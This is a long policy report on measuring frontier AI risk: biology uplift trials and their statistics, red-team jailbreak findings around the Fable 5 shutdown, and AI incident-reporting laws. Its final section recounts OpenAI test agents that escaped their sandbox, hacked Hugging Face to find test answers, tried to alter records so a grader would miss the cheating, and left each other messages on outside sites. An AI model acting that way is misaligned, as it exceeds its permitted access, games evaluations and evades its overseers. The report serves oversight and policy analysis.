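Models help beginners most when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI often outscored experts, but the models did even better on their own, so the novices did not make full use of them.

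Laboratory results are weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with ten beginners, which was too small to produce a statistically significant result. It recommends that future studies focus on how models help rather than on significance.

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks of tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus. They assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

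Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

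One possible reason for the weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed a planning step that required only a computer, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people then succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

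People who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. Still, the finding makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

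| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Viability of an attack plan | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Accuracy on a ten-point scale | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students; neither significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups | Score on a written plan | 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
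| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 without AI | Quality of a written protocol | Significantly better, but 4.3 fatal errors on average |
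| Gupta and colleagues | 527 teams of non-experts | Expert ratings of attack plans | Material improvement for radiological attacks only |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which models give large uplift in information but have a small and uncertain effect on the whole process from idea to attack.

### Statistical power

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size really exists. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed with the internet alone and a model doubles this to 10%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

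**n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square bracket comes to 0.1375 and the denominator to 0.0025, so the trial needs about 430 people per group.

With 75 people per group, researchers would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the power is only about 21%, which means that roughly four out of five such trials would find no significant effect even if the model doubled the success rate.

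Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were far harder than expected. Using the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their 36% is higher than the 21% above partly because they tested only for an improvement and the starting success rate was higher.

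A larger trial would be affordable. METR (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, puts the original trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost just under $11 million, but the actual cost would probably be much lower because most of the costs are fixed. According to the article, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Time is another problem, because companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

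Company trials tend to be much smaller. In one of Anthropic's chemistry trials for Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends that developers state what such a small trial does and does not have enough statistical power to show.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds, depends on the baseline it is compared with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline and estimates that world's risk from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. In an uplift trial, the control group is the baseline.

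Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners succeed at a task 1% of the time without tools, 4% with internet search, 9% with last year's model and 10% with the new one. The new model multiplies success by 10 compared with no tools, by 2.5 compared with internet search and by about 1.1 compared with last year's model. A policy that required stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubled success would cover the new model under the first two baselines but not the third.

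The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company deciding whether to withhold one model has reason to compare it with the models people could use instead, though it has to assume that rivals will keep those models available and not improve their safeguards. A regulator can write rules for every developer at once, so it needs to know how much risk all the models together add. A baseline without AI is better for measuring that.

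Updating the baseline as new models come out can also let total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by 20% over the previous one, and the policy allows increases up to 25%. Every release would pass, but after five releases the success rate would be about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a "slippery slope". Anthropic avoided the problem in its Mythos Preview tests by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

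A fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce over time. Search engines now include AI answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group may use chatbots after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the trial's devices and network, yet four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using some. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions, but keeping AI out of a control group will get harder as people use it for more of their everyday work.

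### What the trials cannot show

The participants in Active Site's trial differed from real attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They had eight weeks, could not ask other people for help and were not allowed to study the techniques at home. A patient attacker could practise for a year and learn to use the models better. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. METR says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI.

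Skilled attackers are a bigger gap, because the trial tested only beginners. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced equipment. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a skilled team's from 30% to 36%. The beginner's chance triples while the team's grows by only a fifth, but the team gains six percentage points and the beginner two. Which of them adds more risk depends on how many of each try, which a trial cannot measure.

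Results also go out of date. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, about a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model.

Finally, every trial uses a substitute for the dangerous task, and even a trial with a good substitute may miss rare successes. If nobody in a group of 75 succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 4%.

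### Whether "no significant effect" means safe

A regulator should not treat "no significant effect" as proof of safety, because that would reward weak trials. A developer could test ten people per group and have a good chance of passing even if its model made a large difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers could instead check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they should run a larger trial. Developers would then have a reason to recruit more people.

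By this test, Active Site's trial did not rule out a doubling of success, because its interval extended to 2.62. It did give evidence against a fivefold increase for beginners using models from mid-2025. That is useful because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters had also predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did.

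A regulator would still need to allow for better models and more skilled users. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

Few developers could run a trial before every release if each trial had to rule out a doubling of the success rate. If 5% of beginners succeeded without AI and the model had no effect, a trial would need roughly 620 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. A trial designed to detect a doubling would need about 430 per group.

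Under the break-even rule, a null result from a small trial is a poor reason to remove a safeguard that has only minor drawbacks. The same result can count against a withdrawal that has major drawbacks if the case for withdrawal depends on beginners getting much better at laboratory work.

METR argues that it may be tolerable to release a model before the next large trial if the company can still tighten the model's safeguards after a worrying result. A company that publishes the weights needs the result before release.

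## Red-team findings and the shutdown of Fable 5

Uplift trials often use a model without its full safeguards, but the public gets it with the safeguards on. Red teams test those safeguards by trying to break them. In June 2026, a red-team finding helped prompt a US government order that took a frontier model off the market three days after its release.

### One success and many failures

Proving that a safeguard is sound is as hard as ruling out a dangerous capability. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail, but failed attempts only limit how easy a jailbreak could be to find.

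Fable 5 shows how loose that limit can be. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. If the total was 3,000 hours and testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 2,000 equally skilled outsiders who each spent ten hours on the released model would find about 20 on average. The true rate may be far lower, and most outsiders are less skilled than professional testers, but a popular model can attract more attempts in a week than any company can pay for before release.

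A successful red-team attack can seem to prove more than it does. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which work in only a few cases. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by a group that runs public red-team events, calls this vulnerability a fundamental limitation of language models. If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in any model, finding one in Fable 5 does little to show whether it is more dangerous than other models. The details of the jailbreak would be much better evidence.

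### What a finding has to state

**Breadth** is the range of harmful tasks that the technique unblocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a few tasks, but an attacker with a dozen of them may not need a universal one, so testers should also report how hard it was to adapt the technique to a second task.

A jailbreak's severity depends on what the testers got out of the model, and a safeguard can fail without releasing anything harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A "minor" jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, while a "narrow harmful" one unlocks something the company really wants to block. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models, so testers can report more jailbreaks that technically succeed but do no harm.

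**Reproducibility** and **effort required of the attacker** should be assessed together. If a technique works once in 200 attempts, an attacker who can automate the attempts may not be deterred. But if the developer closes each account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker will need about ten accounts per success. When a finding leaves out the success rate, or the skill and time involved, readers can't tell how serious the threat is.

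The last question is **whether other models produce the same output**. If they do so without a jailbreak, the jailbreak adds almost no risk. But this comparison covers only the output testers obtained. On a stronger model, the same jailbreak might be the first step to something worse, because it could release abilities that a weaker model lacks.

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The June proposal left open how to combine the scores. Adding them would be a mistake, because with ten points per criterion, a jailbreak that was broad, effortless and already public would score 30 out of 40 even if it provided nothing people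 couldn't get from a search engine.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which uses the model to defend software. The company was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic was fighting in court.

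Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's report triggered the government's action. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice and that it does not discuss the details.

How word of the jailbreak got from Amazon to the government is less certain. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. On their account, chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he reportedly did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him.

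Officials contacted Anthropic on June 12, and the two sides disagree about what was said. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

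The department allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

### The government's account

Lutnick's letter is the main official document. It warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026), which cites a copy of the letter.

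David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller account on June 13, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and he denied any link to the dispute with the Pentagon. His claims are on the record but second-hand, because he presented them as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

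In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified before a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, and would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. His testimony is good evidence that officials made some assessment, but it doesn't show what they found.

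The most alarming claims come from anonymous sources. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It was unclear how the White House learned of this. The suspicion was plausible, because outsiders had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model in April.

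An unnamed official also said that the government left other companies alone because no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the government singled out Anthropic, since a failed safeguard matters more when it protects a more dangerous model.

### Anthropic's account

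Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

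Anthropic gave more evidence in its second statement, on June 30. It had tested less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do this too.

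Anthropic had strong reasons to play the matter down because it had filed to sell shares to the public. Its first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Outsiders would need Amazon's report to check the comparison with other models, and that report is not public. One expert who saw a copy, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, wrote that the report concerned defensive security work and not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

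Anthropic's account of the alleged refusal also comes from anonymous sources. One told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true, since Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and officials who wanted a promise to act may have taken this as a refusal.

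Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Even at a 99% block rate, a persistent attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help with an attack. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which Kessler had named as the body that should make such assessments, came to think highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order. CAISI may have thought differently on June 12, before two weeks of testing.

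### The five questions applied

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor; unnamed officials say it opened the model's full cyber abilities | Published tests of the technique on other tasks |
| Severity | Some vulnerabilities, and code demonstrating how to exploit one | Amazon's report |
| Reproducibility | Unnamed officials say five other companies also found a workaround | A success rate before the fix |
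| Cost to the attacker | Almost nothing | The time, skill and money that Amazon's researchers needed |
| Other models | Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models did the same | A comparison by the government |

On this evidence, the finding was a good reason to demand a repair but not to withdraw the model. If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration, the output Amazon obtained posed almost no additional risk. The withdrawal cut off access for hundreds of millions of people, including programmers who used the model to repair software. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its losses.

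The government's better argument is that the jailbreak technique might have been extended to attacks that only Mythos can carry out. Comparing outputs with Haiku's would not measure that risk, but testers can check for it by trying the technique on those harder tasks. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and nobody in government has published a test that contradicts this.

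The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model was available only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to begin with, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed little about its risk. Including it makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access, as Lutnick's letter suggests. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had already considered export controls weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they distrusted. Solid intelligence that a foreign military was using the model could have justified strong action even without a jailbreak, but that would be a different kind of evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

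### The experts' letter and its critics

On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security specialists signed the group's *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* within two days. It describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and argues that any model that writes secure code must be able to check whether code is secure. The signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI, but wanted any rules to have a scientific basis, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

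Some security professionals were unimpressed by the letter. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, as saying that its statements contradict each other. They are in tension, because the letter plays down what is special about the models yet calls it dangerous to take "the best capabilities" away from defenders. A model that gives defenders a real advantage will probably also give one to attackers who get past its safeguards. The letter's argument about the specific finding is stronger, because Fable 5 can be better than its rivals overall even though the output Amazon obtained was ordinary.

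Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 what evidence he had used. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, the factual basis for the claimed risk from foreign military intelligence, and the results of any tests on other models. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Jay Obernolte, who signed the letter, later became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

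### Proposals for emergency orders

Lutnick could act without answering such questions because he used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. On his reading, a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more critical and told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

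The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a repairable bug. Before suspending public access, it would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it, and the company could appeal. CAISI would do the safety review, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding.

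Requiring ongoing harm goes too far. It amounts to the "has happened" standard, so the government would have to leave a model online even if testers had found a universal jailbreak, as long as nobody had used it yet. A better condition would be a finding that the bypass is broad and reproducible, and that it gives people abilities they cannot get elsewhere.

The thirty-day limit, however, would not have affected this case, because the department lifted the order after 18 days. If the first order had been limited to one week, the department would have had to produce evidence or let the model return.

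Formal findings may also be too slow in an emergency. Suppose someone publicly posts a universal jailbreak for a model as capable as Mythos. Others can copy it in minutes, and the fastest attack on AISI's hardened range took less than six hours. If officials took two days to write and approve a finding, the attack could be over before the order was issued. CAISI would be a likely bottleneck, since the Atlantic Council itself describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need the review by several departments that licence applications require. Some evidence will also be secret, and publishing enough detail to prove that a jailbreak works could help people use it.

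These objections apply to only some of the proposals. Telling Congress within 48 hours, letting an order expire and allowing an appeal all happen after the model is offline, so they don't delay the shutdown. A full CAISI review or a notice period beforehand could delay it a lot. A written finding need not, if the law lets officials answer the five questions on a single page and say what they don't yet know. If Jassy did call Bessent on June 11, the government had about a day to write that page. It could give secret details to the committees separately, and neither document would have to explain the technique.

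Drastic orders can also discourage people from reporting what they find. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and other testers may now hesitate before telling the government about a flaw in a partner's model. The Atlantic Council argues that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. This is difficult for jailbreaks, because the government usually learns of them only if it finds them itself or someone reports them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that in 2025 the administration had scrapped a Biden-era scheme under which the Commerce Department collected red-team results. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but one company's promise is a poor substitute for a legal duty on all of them, because a duty would make staying silent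 risky too.

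## Incident reports

Capability tests, uplift trials and red-team exercises use a substitute for real harm. An incident report describes something that went wrong in practice, so nobody has to argue about how realistic the substitute was. But developers hold most of the facts, and many of the rules that require them to share those facts apply only after someone has been harmed.

Mandatory reporting is also new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting requirement took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

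### What developers must report, and how fast

The OECD runs a public monitor that separates AI "incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "hazards", in which it could have. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, describes an incident because users had lost data.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident much more narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it results in death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only incident it must report without any harm is a model deceiving it to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use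 the same definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that it is unclear how serious a case has to be. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

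The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these duties apply throughout a model's life, so they also cover unreleased models.

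The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when no one is injured, which California's law does not, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The Act would also bar states from imposing similar duties, so its wider triggers would probably replace California's.

| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline | Triggers that need actual harm | Triggers that accept a near miss |
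|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Death and serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Serious cybersecurity breaches, under the Code |
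| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general can opt in | None in the official summary | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; deception, as in SB 53 |

SB 53's reporting rule is an exception to the usual pattern, in which a light duty requires little evidence. The report can be a few sentences long, yet for most incidents the law applies the strictest of the five evidentiary standards, "has happened". Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if only mass casualties or massive damage count, the government will learn little from the reports.

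### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in an isolated test environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and were trying to cheat. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

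The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from access to a single server to administrator access across several of the company's systems in less than 13 hours. They also misused a customer's account at a second company and a customer's application at a third. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and no one was injured. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

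| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training, agents try to get around limits on their internet access and begin leaving each other messages on an internal service |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they decide not to stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the internal service, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
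| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the break-in, and it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

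OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. The company had at least three earlier chances to act: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. It accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

These signals look clearer in hindsight. Agents try many odd things in training, and most lead nowhere. In July, OpenAI did repair the flaws it had found and report one to the software's maker, but the agents then found another. Restarting the tests within two days is harder to defend, because by then staff knew that an intruder had gained administrator control during a hacking test.

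Outsiders can't check much of this. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The public account of the warnings in May therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Why California did not require a report

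At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

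Neither reason matches the statute. KQED leaves out the deception trigger, which requires no injury. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to that trigger and covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED is right that the law gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state but does not require them to tell the public.

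Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether its agents met every part of the deception trigger. When Arnold and Llerena considered this in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI later reported that the agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating, and that they wrote openly about this in their reasoning.

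OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors finally received, and that it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. This may not matter legally, because the law refers to a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which can describe an aim as well as a result.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage does so. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI called the abilities its agents had shown "a critical shift in the security landscape". The state's conclusion is defensible, but a lawyer could have credibly argued the opposite.

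A deeper problem with the trigger is that a developer must judge whether the risk has risen before it has to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should provide information about whether the risk has risen, rather than depend on the developer already having it. The testing rule in the Toxic Substances Control Act had the same flaw.

A duty to report loss of control even when nobody is injured might have made a difference. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw that agents were on the internet without permission. Under California's 15-day limit, a report would have been due by about June 10, a month before the break-in. To write even a brief report to a state office, somebody at OpenAI would have had to find out what had happened, though the report alone would not have stopped the agents.

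OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euractiv. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the break-in as reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The FRONTIER Act would very probably cover a similar case as a loss of control.

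### The incidents that nobody had to report

Other companies soon disclosed their own cases. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar escape within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

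Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. In September, independent researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had been using the wiki as a message board since May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, after the discovery, OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

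A week later, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. According to Euractiv, the company had filed no formal report on either case with the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI has since published its own framework for reporting such behaviour, along with further cases.

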